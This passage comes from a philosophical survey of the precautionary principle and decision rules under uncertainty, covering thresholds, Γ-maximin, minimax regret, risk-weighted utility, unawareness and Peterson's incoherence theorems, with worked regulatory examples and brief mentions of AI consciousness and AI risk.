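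Making these stories more realistic makes matters worse for the model in one way. Real health experts would not agree that there will be at most 9,999 patients. They would give a range, with some small chance of far more. If every option carries some chance of catastrophe, two options will hardly ever have exactly the same chance. The first part of the utility will then decide nearly every choice, and ordinary costs and benefits will almost never count.

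The regulator could avoid this by ignoring small differences in probability, but its preferences could then form a cycle, even with a sharp cut-off. Suppose the regulator ignores differences of less than one percentage point, and three options carry a 1%, 1.6% and 2.2% chance of catastrophe, each with larger benefits than the one before. The regulator prefers the 1.6% option to the 1% option, and the 2.2% option to the 1.6% option, because the benefits are larger. But it also prefers the 1% option to the 2.2% option, because their probabilities differ by more than one point.

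### Whether the model only has to be roughly right

Bartha, DesRoches and Steel defended the model on practical grounds before Stefánsson published his trilemma. They argue that in some high-stakes decisions, the probabilities and utilities are too unclear for standard decision theory. In others, there may be no gamble actually on offer that anyone would accept, given the realistic range of values. In both cases people need to act, and a rule that treats catastrophe as incomparably worse gives them a simple reason for precaution. Steel and Bartha call the model a "sufficiently good approximation", likely to work better in practice than one that demands exact probabilities.

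Stefánsson largely accepts this. He says that his results rely on unrealistic assumptions, and that people may often be justified in using the model despite them. He adds that the trilemma may be a problem with precaution itself, in which case the model represents the principle accurately.

The lexical rule is a safe shortcut to the expected-value answer when a threat is both terrible and reasonably likely. In the payoff table, the break-even loss is 8,910 when *p* is 1%. A regulator who is sure that *p* is at least 1% and that the loss exceeds that figure can follow the rule without further calculation, because a full calculation would give the same answer. For a one-in-a-million threat, the loss would have to exceed about 90 million. Where the rule and expected value disagree, at very small probabilities, the regulator needs a different argument for the rule.

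### Which risks are small enough to ignore

The case for a de minimis threshold begins with everyday decisions. *How to Model Lexical Priority* (Smith 2025) starts from the view that no number of mild headaches could outweigh one life. That view may rule out driving to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend, because the drive has a minute chance of killing somebody.

Treating a death as infinitely bad doesn't help, because any nonzero probability multiplied by infinity is still infinite. A doctor choosing between drugs with a 20%, 1% and one-in-a-hundred-million chance of killing a patient would have to regard all three as equally bad. Utilities with several parts solve that problem, since the doctor can compare the probabilities of death directly. But they still forbid the drive, so Smith lets people disregard risks below a threshold before they compare the options.

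This creates a new difficulty, which he illustrates with a pile of ten million pills, ten of them deadly and the rest painkillers. With a threshold of one in five million, the chance of handing a friend a deadly pill is one in a million, which is too high to ignore. But the chance of handing over any particular deadly pill is only one in ten million. Someone who lists the ten deadly pills as separate outcomes may disregard each of them, and so disregard the risk of poisoning. If they also list every painkiller separately, every outcome falls below the threshold and there is nothing left to evaluate.

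A company could divide a 5% chance of catastrophe into ten failure mechanisms of 0.5% each, and a regulator that ignores risks below a 1% threshold might dismiss them one at a time. Risks can also add up across products. If an agency approved ten chemicals, each with an independent 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined chance would be about 4.9%. An agency with a threshold must therefore decide whether to apply it to each mechanism, each product or a whole industry.

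Smith's solution is to set the threshold by how abnormal an outcome would be instead of how improbable. An outcome is abnormal to the extent that it would need a special explanation. A fatal crash on a short drive by a sober driver in a sound car would need one, such as failed brakes, so people may disregard it. If one pill in a billion is deadly, drawing it at random needs no more explanation than drawing any other, so nobody may disregard it. Dividing an outcome into smaller parts cannot make every part abnormal, and Smith proves that his model's results eventually stop changing as the list of outcomes becomes more detailed.

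Smith's model could help under Knightian uncertainty, because an engineer who can't give a probability for a disaster may still be able to say that it would require several safeguards to fail. The model is less useful for an entirely new technology, since nobody yet knows how the technology normally behaves. Smith also admits that his model might let people ignore a likely disaster, because an outcome can be abnormal and yet quite probable.

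He is trying to show that lexical priority can fit into decision theory, but his model doesn't remove Stefánsson's problem. Stefánsson argues that the 2022 version also has a precise cut-off, so a slight difference in abnormality can have extreme consequences. The 2025 version measures abnormality in whole steps. A defender might say that a full step is a real difference, because the disaster would then need noticeably more explanation, but they would have to explain how large a step is.

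### When nobody can tell whether the threshold has been reached

A threshold for precaution is useless to a regulator who cannot tell whether a threat meets it. McClelland (2026) makes this objection in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* to precautionary proposals for protecting AI systems that might be sentient, meaning able to have experiences that feel good or bad. These proposals would have developers take fairly cheap precautions once the probability of sentience is high enough. The philosopher Jonathan Birch declines to put a number on that probability and refers instead to a chance that it would be "irresponsible to ignore".

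McClelland objects that researchers disagree about which features of a system indicate consciousness, how much weight each deserves, and whether any of them apply to machines. Any estimate of the probability that a system is conscious would have such a wide margin of error that the true probability could lie on either side of the threshold. Some writers propose avoiding the problem by not building any system whose consciousness is uncertain. But people also disagree about which systems those are, since some are confident that current language models are not conscious and others do not share that confidence.

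A regulator could treat the threshold as met whenever any credible estimate exceeds it. Precautions would then apply if the threshold were 1% and estimates ranged from 0.1% to 10%. This rule gives an answer, but it would require precautions in many more cases, and people would argue about whose estimates are credible. Under Steel's meta-precautionary principle, the regulator should avoid a threshold that leads to endless delay, but the principle doesn't specify a replacement.

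McClelland suggests asking a question that is easier to answer, which is whether an AI system has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious. Sharks have only one type of colour receptor, so biologists can conclude that they don't experience colour without knowing whether they are conscious. Similarly, researchers might find that an AI system has no states of the relevant kind, and so rule out sentience. But this method can't confirm sentience. If a system does have such states, researchers still need to know whether it is conscious, and precautions for every such system might protect a great many machines that feel nothing. McClelland concludes that this revision does not rescue the precautionary principle, and prefers not to build systems with such states at all. He accepts that this could have a drawback if advanced AI turned out to need them.

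His pessimism rests on the difficulty of explaining consciousness, so it doesn't fully apply to chemicals or crops, where further tests often narrow the range of possible harms. The search for a necessary condition applies more readily. If a laboratory shows that a compound breaks down within days, it can rule out harm from long-term accumulation, even if nobody knows how poisonous the compound is.

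### Precaution as a political principle

In *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar (2023) give up the search for a rule of rational choice that always puts safety first. They agree with critics that caution is not essential to good decisions, and that people sometimes have good reasons to accept grave risks for a gain, as heroes do.

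Other writers have based precaution on morality instead. One such argument is that it is wrong to impose a risk on people who have not consented to it, just as it is wrong to play Russian roulette with someone else's head, however small the chance of killing them and however much anyone would gain. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar accept this as a moral obligation but deny that it can serve as a principle for public decisions. Motor traffic kills people who never agreed to the risk, and there is little uncertainty that it does. Governments allow it anyway, partly for cheap and fast transport, which is not a moral goal.

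They conclude that precaution is a political principle for deciding what a community should do, given its own ends and means. Most societies want to protect people from risks they haven't accepted, but they also want other things, and the principle is meant to make these aims compatible. A country suffering from famine may therefore reasonably accept farming methods that a rich country would reject.

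To make this usable, they propose a pattern of argument that each community could adapt through public debate. Someone who appeals to precaution against a technology must establish five things:

1. The technology can produce the benefit it is meant to produce.
2. It is scientifically plausible that the technology would cause a certain harm.
3. The harm is significant.
4. There is no morally acceptable scenario in which the possible victims would give informed consent to the risk.
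5. If the harm happened, the benefit would not compensate for it.

If all five hold, the community should use a practicable alternative that imposes no such risk. If there is none, it may allow the technology only with satisfactory measures to avoid or reduce the harm. If neither is available, it should ban the technology until new evidence justifies reconsidering the ban.

The proposed scheme would make it clearer who has to do what in a dispute. In 2001 Ireland asked an international tribunal to act against British plants that released nuclear waste into the Irish Sea. Two judges discussed precaution explicitly, mainly considering which country had to prove its case. Under the scheme, the tribunal would have asked whether there was a scientifically plausible way the waste could harm living things. Both countries could have contributed evidence, and neither would have had to prove how likely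 the harm was. The scheme also discourages blanket measures. When about 50 countries banned flights from South Africa to keep out the Omicron variant of Covid-19, there was already evidence that it was circulating worldwide. A government using the scheme would have had to assess the flight ban separately from other restrictions.

The scheme also avoids the absolute priority that causes problems for the lexical model, because a large enough benefit can make the fifth premise false. But read literally, the fifth premise compares only the sizes of the benefit and the harm, not their probabilities. In the regulator's example, a benefit of 100 doesn't compensate for a loss of 1,000, so the scheme calls for precautions at any plausible probability, however low. If the benefit were 2,000, the scheme would not restrict the technology even if the hazard were 90% likely.

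The fifth premise of Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar's scheme prevents contradictory conclusions, but only if the harms can be ranked. They claim that the scheme cannot produce contradictions because it is a valid form of argument, yet one person could use a valid scheme against releasing a new drug early and another could use it against the delay. The fifth premise lets only one of these arguments succeed. If the lives saved by early release don't make up for the injuries it causes, then avoiding those injuries does make up for the lives lost through delay. If the two harms can't be ranked, neither compensates for the other, and the scheme could condemn both early release and delay.

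Treating precaution as political also reduces its authority. The principle binds a community because that community wants to protect people from risks they have not accepted. The fourth premise extends this protection to future generations because it is based on what they could acceptably consent to, rather than what they have agreed to. But if the people alive now placed little value on protecting their descendants, the political principle would give them no reason to value it more, and critics would have to appeal to the moral obligation that the principle was meant to replace.

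## Whether missing probabilities favour caution

Gardiner's case for maximin applies when regulators have no usable probabilities. Some economists deny that this ever happens. Even if they are wrong, it doesn't follow that missing probabilities favour caution over going ahead.

### Whether Knightian uncertainty exists

Sunstein quotes the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1976 that he did not believe the distinction between risk and uncertainty was valid. Friedman followed the statistician L. J. Savage, who treated a probability as a person's degree of belief, which their choices reveal. Suppose someone can bet either that a certain bridge will collapse this year or that they will draw the one black ball from a bag of a hundred balls, for the same prize. If they have no preference between the bets, they are treating the collapse as having a probability of 1%. Friedman concluded that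 "we may treat people as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event".

Regulators who judge by expected value also act as if the probability of a hazard were below 8.3% when they permit the technology in the payoff table, and above 8.3% when they restrict it. Friedman's followers could say that a regulator who refuses to name a figure is merely hiding it.

Sunstein accepts that people's choices imply probabilities, but points out that so do the choices his two Labrador retrievers make about cars, strangers and mysterious noises. He thinks Knight was asking whether a probability has an objective basis, not whether people act as if they had assigned a probability. Elster's example of democracy in Norway rests on the same distinction.

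Sunstein also imagines an urn of 250 balls, in which drawing a blue ball wins $1,000 and drawing a green one loses $1,000. The organiser won't say how many there are of each colour. A person can decide whether to play, but nobody can infer from that decision what is in the urn. The decision may not even reflect a single estimate of the chance of drawing blue. Some people would rather bet on a fair coin than on either colour. If their preferences reflected probabilities, they would have to believe that blue and green are each less than 50% likely, but both can't be true if every ball is blue or green. Economists call this pattern the Ellsberg paradox.

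A follower of Savage can reply that these people are making a mistake, and that a consistent person would settle on one probability. But consistency doesn't determine which probability is right. A regulator who settled on 2% and another who settled on 20% could both be consistent, though one would permit the technology and the other would restrict it.

Sunstein concedes that pure Knightian uncertainty is "pretty rare" in regulation. Food safety, workplace safety and air pollution involve enough repeated cases to give frequencies. Elsewhere, analysts may be able to give a range for a probability, or to say how likely each of its possible values is. If they can say how likely each value is, the missing probability is no longer a problem for a single decision. A regulator who thinks *p* is equally likely to be 1% or 10% can use 5.5%, because an option's expected value depends only on the average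 probability.

If pure cases are rare, Gardiner's argument applies only to what Sunstein calls exotic cases. Sunstein adds that some of these are real, such as the early stage of a pandemic or the arrival of a new technology. He asks whether the probability that artificial intelligence will cause horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and sees no basis for an answer. In the regulator's example, though, all four probabilities are above 8.3%, so it would not matter which was right.

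### Decisions that need no precise probability

Break-even analysis relies on this fact. In another of Sunstein's examples, a cybersecurity regulation would cost $100 million and bring benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion, so the government should adopt it whatever the probabilities.

If the lowest benefit were $50 million instead, the government would need only a rough idea of the probabilities. Suppose the benefit will be either $50 million or $5 billion. The regulation is then worthwhile if the larger benefit has a probability of more than about 1%, so officials could decide even if they didn't know whether that probability was 5% or 40%.

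When the range includes the break-even point, a regulator could apply the Principle of Insufficient Reason, under which people who know nothing about the probabilities should treat every possibility as equally likely. Sunstein reports some survey evidence that people do this, but he considers the principle arbitrary. The result depends on how someone lists the possibilities. If the regulator lists only "harmless" and "hazardous", each gets 50%, and restriction wins by 5 to −450. With twelve ways for the technology to be harmless and one for it to be hazardous, the hazard gets about 7.7%, and permission wins.

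Keynes described three other substitutes for knowledge: expecting the future to resemble the present, trusting current prices, and copying everyone else. Sunstein's modern equivalents are assuming that artificial intelligence will be safe because earlier inventions caused no horrific harm, judging the risks of climate change by flood insurance premiums, and relying on the wisdom of crowds to predict a pandemic. Keynes thought such techniques were "liable to collapse" because people know so little about the future.

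### Rules for a set of probabilities

The regulator can keep the whole set of probabilities consistent with the evidence instead of inventing a single number. Several decision rules work with such a set.

Gamma-maximin selects the option whose lowest expected value across a set of probability distributions is highest. It gives the same result as ordinary maximin if the set contains every possible distribution, and the same result as maximising expected value if the set contains only one.

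E-admissibility, which the philosopher Isaac Levi championed, keeps every option that is best on at least one probability in the set.

A version of minimax regret can also be used when a probability is known only to lie within a range. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) describes a doctor who knows only such a range for the probability that a patient is ill, and must choose between monitoring and aggressive treatment. At each probability, an option's regret is how far its expected value falls below that of the better option. The doctor minimises the largest regret by choosing aggressive treatment if the midpoint of the range is above the break-even probability, at which the two options have equal expected value.

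In the regulator's example, permission has an expected value of 100 − 1,100*p* and restriction 10 − 10*p*. The rules give these results:

| Range for *p* | Lowest value of permitting | Lowest value of restricting | E-admissible options | Γ-maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 5% | 45 | 9.5 | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| 1% to 10% | −10 | 9 | Both | Restrict | Permit |
| 1% to 20% | −120 | 8 | Both | Restrict | Restrict |
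| 10% to 20% | −120 | 8 | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict |
| 0% to 100% | −1,000 | 0 | Both | Restrict | Restrict |

If the regulator knows only that *p* is between 1% and 5%, every rule permits the technology. Not knowing the probability therefore isn't enough to favour caution. The range must also extend past the break-even probability, and whether it does depends on how wide the range is and how much is at stake.

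When the range for *p* extends past the point where restriction becomes the better option, whether ignorance favours caution depends on the decision rule. If a regulator knows that *p* is exactly 5%, permission is worth 45 and restriction 9.5, so the regulator permits the technology. If the regulator knows only that *p* is between 1% and 9%, the midpoint is still 5%, but Γ-maximin requires restriction because it compares the options' worst cases. Both occur at 9%, where permission is worth 1 and restriction 9.1. Minimax regret would still permit the technology.

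Minimax regret restricts the technology under complete ignorance only because the loss is so large. If permitting a hazardous technology caused a loss of 50 instead of 1,000, the break-even probability would be about 64%. The midpoint of a range from 0% to 100% is 50%, which is below break-even, so minimax regret would permit the technology. Γ-maximin would still restrict it to avoid the possible loss of 50.

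Γ-maximin also gives great influence to whoever sets the top of the range. In this example, the rule permits the technology if the range is 1% to 8% but restricts it if the range is 1% to 9%. A single expert who is more pessimistic than the others could change the decision, if the regulator considers that expert credible.

### Weighing trade-offs before applying caution

Stewart's two-step rule in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* applies E-admissibility first and Γ-maximin second. In the regulator's example, this always gives the same result as Γ-maximin alone. Both options get worse as *p* rises, so each has its lowest expected value at the top of the range. Γ-maximin therefore picks the option that is better there, and that option is E-admissible because it has the higher expected value at that probability.

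The two rules can differ when there are more options. Suppose a government expects an epidemic of either strain A or strain B of a virus, and the probability of strain A is between 30% and 70%. The government can buy a vaccine against one strain or a general drug that works moderately well against both.

| Purchase | Lives saved if strain A spreads | Lives saved if strain B spreads | Expected lives saved |
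|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine A | 100,000 | 0 | 30,000 to 70,000 |
| Vaccine B | 0 | 100,000 | 30,000 to 70,000 |
| General drug | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |

Γ-maximin selects the drug because it saves 40,000 people whichever strain spreads. But whatever the probability of each strain, one of the vaccines would save at least 50,000 people in expectation. So the drug is not E-admissible, and Stewart's rule rejects it, leaving the two vaccines tied.

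Rejecting the drug need not be reckless if the government can split its money between the vaccines and half as much of each saves half as many people. The split would save 50,000 people whichever strain spread, which is better than the drug in either case. Stewart's rule selects this split. It is E-admissible because it ties with both vaccines when the probability is 50%, and it has the highest guaranteed result of the remaining options. If the government couldn't split its money, many people would still prefer the drug, and they would not obviously be wrong.

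The lexical model of Bartha and his co-authors reverses Stewart's order. If *p* is between 1% and 5% and the hazard is a catastrophe, their rule restricts the technology, whereas Stewart's permits it. Stewart defends his order by saying that caution can recommend an option only if it is best on at least one reasonable view of the probabilities. He admits that this requirement, E-admissibility, can be weak when uncertainty is high, and some critics find it too permissive. He adds that some people would object to both orders because they think a large enough gain in safety is worth some loss of expected value, and a large enough gain in expected value is worth some loss of safety.

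### When the benefits are uncertain too

A technology's benefits can have unknown probabilities, just as its hazards can. Sunstein describes a technology whose costs and benefits could each be anywhere from zero to $900 billion, or much more, with no known probabilities for either. If missing probabilities are a reason to take an unproven danger seriously, they seem to be an equally good reason to take an unproven benefit seriously.

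Suppose the regulator's technology might also be the only way to stop a future plague, which would cause a loss of 1,000 if it struck without the technology. The plague has probability *q*, whether or not the technology is hazardous. If both *p* and *q* might be as high as 20%, the lowest expected value of permission is still −120, but the lowest for restriction falls from 8 to about −194. Under Γ-maximin, the regulator would then permit the technology, and would restrict it only if *q* could not be higher than about 12.7%.

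Γ-maximin is therefore biased against options with bad possible results, whether or not they involve new technologies. If the worst result of going without a technology is as bad as the worst result of using it, missing probabilities give no general support to restriction. A possible benefit that only makes a good result better has less effect. For example, if a technology might be worth either 100 or 10,000 when it proves harmless, Γ-maximin uses 100.

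Sunstein thinks regulators should sometimes do the opposite and follow maximax. If two options have roughly equal worst cases and one has an immeasurably better best case, he would choose that one. This is hard to dispute, since regulators lose nothing by it. A defender of precaution could accept it and reply that many technologies promise convenience or profit but threaten far greater harm. That argument is about the stakes, and it would be just as good if the probabilities were known.

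### Aversion to risk as a reason for caution

In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), the philosopher Lara Buchak distinguishes two attitudes that lead people to concentrate on bad outcomes. Ambiguity-aversion means deciding pessimistically when there are no precise probabilities, as Γ-maximin does. Risk-avoidance means giving extra weight to worse outcomes even when the probabilities are precise. Buchak argues that risk-avoidance is the better foundation for the precautionary principle because it identifies the ethical facts that should matter to the principle's supporters.

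This seems to describe what worries many of them. Suppose someone opposes a technology because they think it has between a 1% and 9% chance of destroying civilisation. Learning that the probability is exactly 5% would hardly reassure them. Yet in the regulator's example, the same information changed the recommendation of Γ-maximin from restriction to permission.

Buchak's theory replaces expected utility with risk-weighted expected utility. For an option with two possible outcomes, the calculation is:

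Value = worse outcome + *r*(probability of the better outcome) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

The function *r* represents a person's attitude to risk. If *r* leaves the probability unchanged, the result is the ordinary expected value. For a risk-avoidant person, *r* lowers the probability, for example by squaring it.

In one of Buchak's examples, someone can train as a lawyer, with a 99% chance of a success worth 1, or as a musician, with a 10% chance of a success worth 10. Failure is worth 0 in either career. Music has a slightly higher expected value, at 1 compared with 0.99 for law. If the person squares the probabilities, law is worth about 0.98 and music 0.1. Buchak thinks both choices are reasonable, because people may decide for themselves how to trade safety against the chance of something much better.

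In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) applies the theory to a simplified choice between two climate policies. Unrestricted industry carries a 5% chance of six degrees of warming, while limiting emissions reduces that chance to 1% but gives up some benefits. The results for future people are as follows. The last column raises the probability of the better outcome to the power of 2.5, which gives the worse half of outcomes nearly five times the weight of the better half.

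| Policy | If severe warming occurs | If it does not | Expected value | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted industry | −10,000 | 500 | −25 | −764 |
| Limited emissions | −10,000 | 0 | −100 | −248 |

Risk-avoidance reverses the decision in this example even though no probabilities are missing. In the regulator's example, the same attitude lowers the break-even probability from 8.3% to about 3.4%. For any *p* between 4% and 8%, a regulator who maximised expected value would permit the technology, and a risk-avoidant one would restrict it. More precise evidence about where *p* lies in that range would not resolve their disagreement, because it is about risk.

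Since many attitudes to risk are reasonable, Buchak needs a separate argument for why governments should adopt a cautious one. She proposes that people who decide for someone whose attitude to risk they don't know should assume that the person is as risk-avoidant as anyone could reasonably be. For example, a driver who discovers that the back seatbelts are broken needs the passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but not to fix the belts and arrive late. Nobody knows how future people feel about risk, so by this rule governments should assume that they are very cautious. Present people might prefer unrestricted industry, but Buchak argues that future people are at least as numerous and have more to lose.

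She admits that she doesn't know why caution should be the default. Her seatbelt example makes this default look natural partly because being late matters so little. If the driver were taking an injured passenger to hospital, stopping to fix the belts would need at least as much justification as driving without them. The case for defaulting to caution is therefore weaker when precautions also cause deaths.

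Buchak's approach is less extreme than maximin, which she thinks is unreasonable because it gives no weight to good outcomes. Under her theory, a precaution can be too expensive. But the theory needs probabilities, and she leaves open what a government should do when these are imprecise. She suggests that if every model puts the probability of a disaster at or above some threshold, precautions may be justified under every model. In the regulator's example, this works if the range of probabilities starts above 3.4%. If it runs from 1% to 20%, a risk-avoidant regulator would permit the technology at the bottom of the range and restrict it at the top, and would still need a rule such as Γ-maximin to decide.

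### Unknown outcomes and unpleasant surprises

All of these methods require a list of possible outcomes. Nobody who assessed the first refrigerants listed damage to the ozone layer. *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle* (Grant and Quiggin, 2012) argues that cost-benefit analysis can never include every relevant possibility, so precaution has a role even for people who accept cost-benefit analysis for familiar decisions.

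Sometimes people understand the consequences of one option well, while another option depends heavily on "unknown unknowns". If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis that includes only known risks will underestimate the harm from the less familiar option. The precautionary principle can be a rule of thumb for correcting this bias.

People cannot list the possibilities they have missed, but they can have evidence that they have missed some. Someone whose earlier lists always turned out to be incomplete has reason to expect that the present one is too. A companion paper, *Inductive reasoning about unawareness* (2013), adds that people can also learn this by observing the limits of other people's awareness.

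People who don't know all the possibilities can't use their own analysis to check whether a rule of thumb is worthwhile. By that analysis, departing from the option with the highest expected value can never help and may do harm. Only an observer who knew all the possibilities could calculate the rule's benefit. Grant and Quiggin therefore judge a rule by how well it suits the environment in which people use it.

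They discuss two versions of the principle. The strong form rules out any action that could lead to unfavourable surprises. They concede that this can be too conservative. The modified form allows such an action if it includes a fallback that limits the damage. A regulator using the modified form might allow a trial of a new crop in sealed greenhouses, where the plants would be easy to destroy, but not in open fields.

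The argument depends on whether surprises tend to be unpleasant. This is plausible for chemicals released into an ecosystem or a human body, because there are usually more ways to disrupt a working system than to improve it. Quiggin has applied the idea to complex systems of this kind and to climate change. The idea is less plausible for medical research or computing, where people have often found valuable, unexpected uses. A record of surprises shows that a list of possible outcomes is probably incomplete, but it supports precaution only if the bad surprises outweighed the good ones.

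The argument favours whichever option people understand better, which is not always the status quo. For climate change, that option may be a large cut in emissions rather than continued warming.

Dominitz and Manski have modelled the argument by adding a "residual state" to the list of possible states, to represent everything nobody has thought of. Each state has a degree of membership between 0 and 1, which measures how seriously the decision-maker takes it. Unlike probabilities, these degrees need not add up to one, so a regulator can take the residual state more seriously without taking any other state less seriously. Nobody knows what an option would be worth in the residual state, but the decision-maker may be able to set limits on how much better one option could be than another.

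Their conditions are easy to apply to the regulator's example. Suppose "harmless" has a membership of 0.95, "hazardous" 0.05 and the residual state 0.1. Over the two listed states, permission has a weighted advantage of 45 − 9.5 = 35.5. If the decision-maker maximises the weighted total, the result depends on how much better restriction would be in the residual state:

- If it would be better by at least 355, restriction wins, because 0.1 × 355 = 35.5.
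- If it would be better by at most 355, permission wins.
- If the limits are on either side of 355, such as 100 and 2,000, the choice is unsettled.

Expecting unpleasant surprises therefore justifies restriction only if the surprises are bad enough, and the regulator takes them seriously enough, to outweigh the known advantage of permission.

Minimax regret is easier to satisfy because it depends on the worst surprise rather than the mildest. Over the listed states, the largest weighted regret is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 for permission and 0.95 × 90 = 85.5 for restriction, so the rule favours permission. If restriction could be better by 2,000 in the residual state, the regret from permission rises to 200 and the rule favours restriction. But if permission could also be better by 2,500, the regret from restriction rises to 250 and the rule favours permission again. Possible pleasant surprises matter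 here, just as uncertain benefits did earlier.

Dominitz and Manski apply the idea to climate policy. Manski and other colleagues had earlier compared policies using six climate models, although there was no reason to think any of the six was correct. Dominitz and Manski say that if warming might exceed every model's forecast, it would have been more realistic to add a residual state in which every policy does worse than under any of the six models. Rapid cuts in emissions might then be the safe option, since gradual cuts would be exposed to unpleasant surprises.

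They admit that people may struggle to assign the residual state a degree of membership, and plan to study whether decision-makers find the concept useful. Setting the limits may be harder still, because the regulator must judge how bad a surprise could be without knowing what it would be. The best available evidence is probably the record of similar technologies, including those that turned out better than expected.

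## Whether a precautionary rule can allow trade-offs

Most defenders of precaution want a rule that gives catastrophe special weight but still allows some tiny added risks of it when the benefits are large. Since 2006, several philosophers have tried to prove that no consistent rule can do both.

### Peterson's two theorems

Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, concluded that no version of the precautionary principle can reasonably guide decisions that may lead to "fatal" outcomes, his word for catastrophes. Since people disagree about what the principle means, he looked for modest claims that every version should imply. Two of them matter most here:

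- **Simple precaution:** prefer the option less likely to end in catastrophe, and if two options are equally likely to, treat them as equally good.
- **Qualified precaution:** if two options could end in equally bad catastrophes, prefer the safer one, provided that neither catastrophe is negligibly unlikely and that the riskier option is *sufficiently* more likely to cause one.

He deliberately left "negligibly" and "sufficiently" vague. Neither claim needs numerical probabilities. For example, an official might have good reason to think that solar geoengineering would make a climate catastrophe less likely, but be unable to say by how much (Stefánsson 2018, *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*).

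Peterson combined these claims with four conditions on rational choice:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Dominance | Never prefer an option to one that does at least as well in every possible state of the world |
| Total order | Rank every pair of options, and if X ranks above Y and Y above Z, rank X above Z |
| Covariance | Other things being equal, prefer a bad outcome to be less likely |
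| Archimedean condition | If ordinary prospects get worse, some reduction in the chance of catastrophe makes up for it exactly |

His first theorem is that simple precaution cannot hold together with dominance, total order and covariance. His second is that qualified precaution cannot hold together with dominance, total order and the Archimedean condition.

The Archimedean condition is the one that requires trade-offs. Boyer-Kassem illustrates it with a gamble adapted from Steel, in which results of +10, +5, −5 and −10 are equally likely. Moving ten percentage points of probability from +10 to +5 lowers the expected value by 0.5, and moving ten points from −10 to −5 raises it by the same amount. If −10 is the catastrophe, a slightly smaller chance of it makes up for a smaller chance of +10.

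### Boyer-Kassem's objections and Peterson's reply

Boyer-Kassem objects to the premises of the second theorem, not its logic. He argues first that Peterson treats uncertainty too narrowly. People can compare the outcomes of two options only if they can list those outcomes, and precaution may matter most when they cannot. For example, nobody expected a cattle disease to cause a fatal brain disease in people.

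Peterson (2017), in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, replied that the theorem assumes nothing about what decision-makers know. It requires only that a ranking of the outcomes exists, which they might discover with more information. This answers part of the objection, but a regulator can't apply qualified precaution to an outcome that nobody has thought of. The theorem therefore doesn't cover rules of thumb for unknown outcomes, such as the one Grant and Quiggin propose. Stefánsson accepts this limit but points out that nobody has yet formulated a precise and plausible decision rule for such cases.

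Boyer-Kassem also argues that qualified precaution misstates the principle, because in Peterson's formal version it looks only at each option's most likely catastrophe. He imagines a leaking nuclear plant and two ways to repair it, either of which might kill the repair team. With some numbers added, the case looks like this:

| | Ways the repair could kill the team | Total chance |
|---|---|---|
| Repair X | Five different explosions, 2% each | 10% |
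| Repair Y | One explosion, 6% | 6% |

Y is plainly safer, but qualified precaution recommends X because it compares Y's 6% risk with only one of X's 2% risks. If the plant's engineers list X's five explosions as one entry, the rule recommends Y instead.

Peterson answered that other decision theories also depend on how people describe the problem, and that the merged description is better. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, objected that Peterson did not say why it is better. The five explosions could also cause different disasters, making it unclear which to merge. Stefánsson's answer is more convincing. He applies qualified precaution only where each option has a single possible catastrophe. A principle that also covers harder cases should still give an answer in these easy ones, so any problems that answer leads to are also problems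 for the principle.

Boyer-Kassem's remaining objection is to the Archimedean condition, under which ordinary benefits can sometimes make up for a catastrophe. He argues that catastrophes are treated separately because ordinary benefits cannot make up for them. Anyone who accepts this has no reason to accept the condition, so the theorem shows only that their view conflicts with a condition they reject, not that it is incoherent. He adds that the condition assumes that all outcomes are comparable, including an economic gain in one place and deaths in another.

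According to Boyer-Kassem, Peterson conceded that the intuition behind the Archimedean condition conflicts with precaution. But he suggested that someone could prove a similar theorem for outcomes that nobody can rank, given an account of how to choose between them. One possible rule was that if a person may choose one of two incomparable options, they may also choose the other. Peterson called this rule controversial. It also fails in Stewart's earlier example of three options and two permissible rankings, where X and Y have no settled order but only X is acceptable once Z is available. Boyer-Kassem doubted that the theorem could be extended in this way at all, since both the Archimedean condition and total order would need rewriting.

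### Small risks that add up

Before anyone attempted that extension, Stefánsson strengthened the theorem in a different way. Steel had accepted that his own account implies qualified precaution, but objected to the word "exactly" in the Archimedean condition. If people could sort outcomes only into excellent, good, poor and catastrophic, and evidence only into strong, some, minimal and none, they couldn't say exactly how much extra evidence of an excellent outcome offsets a little more evidence of a catastrophic one.

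Stefánsson therefore requires only that better ordinary prospects can *at least* make up for some increase in the likelihood of catastrophe. He thinks this is possible even with incommensurable goods. Suppose we could measure the freedom and pleasure in a life on separate scales from 1 to 10. Even if no two different mixtures are exactly equal in value, a life with 10 units of pleasure and 2 of freedom might be at least as good as one with 2 of pleasure and 3 of freedom.

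Even with this weaker condition, qualified precaution conflicts with transitivity, the requirement that if X is at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. The proof uses a series of small trades, each of which adds too little risk to trigger precaution and brings enough benefit to be worthwhile. By transitivity, the last option is at least as good as the first. But the total added risk is large enough to trigger precaution, so the first option must be better than the last. The regulator in the earlier example who ignored differences of less than one percentage point fell into such a cycle.

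A defender might replace qualified precaution with a fixed threshold, and prefer any option whose risk of catastrophe is below the threshold to any option whose risk is above it. This version is compatible with transitivity but conflicts with a condition that Stefánsson calls sub-alternative dominance. Under this condition, if one plan is at least as good as another in each of its parts, it should be at least as good overall. For example, someone who would rather live in Boston than in Miami in every season should prefer Boston for the whole year.

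The condition applies only when the parts do not affect one another. A person may reasonably enjoy a few drinks on any particular evening but not want to drink every evening, because the harm builds up. Stefánsson's result holds even without such effects. Suppose the threshold is 1%, and an agency is considering one new chemical for crops and another for livestock, with independent risks of catastrophe:

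| | Risk from crops | Risk from livestock | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods | 0.3% | 0.3% | About 0.6% |
| New chemicals | 0.7% | 0.7% | About 1.4% |

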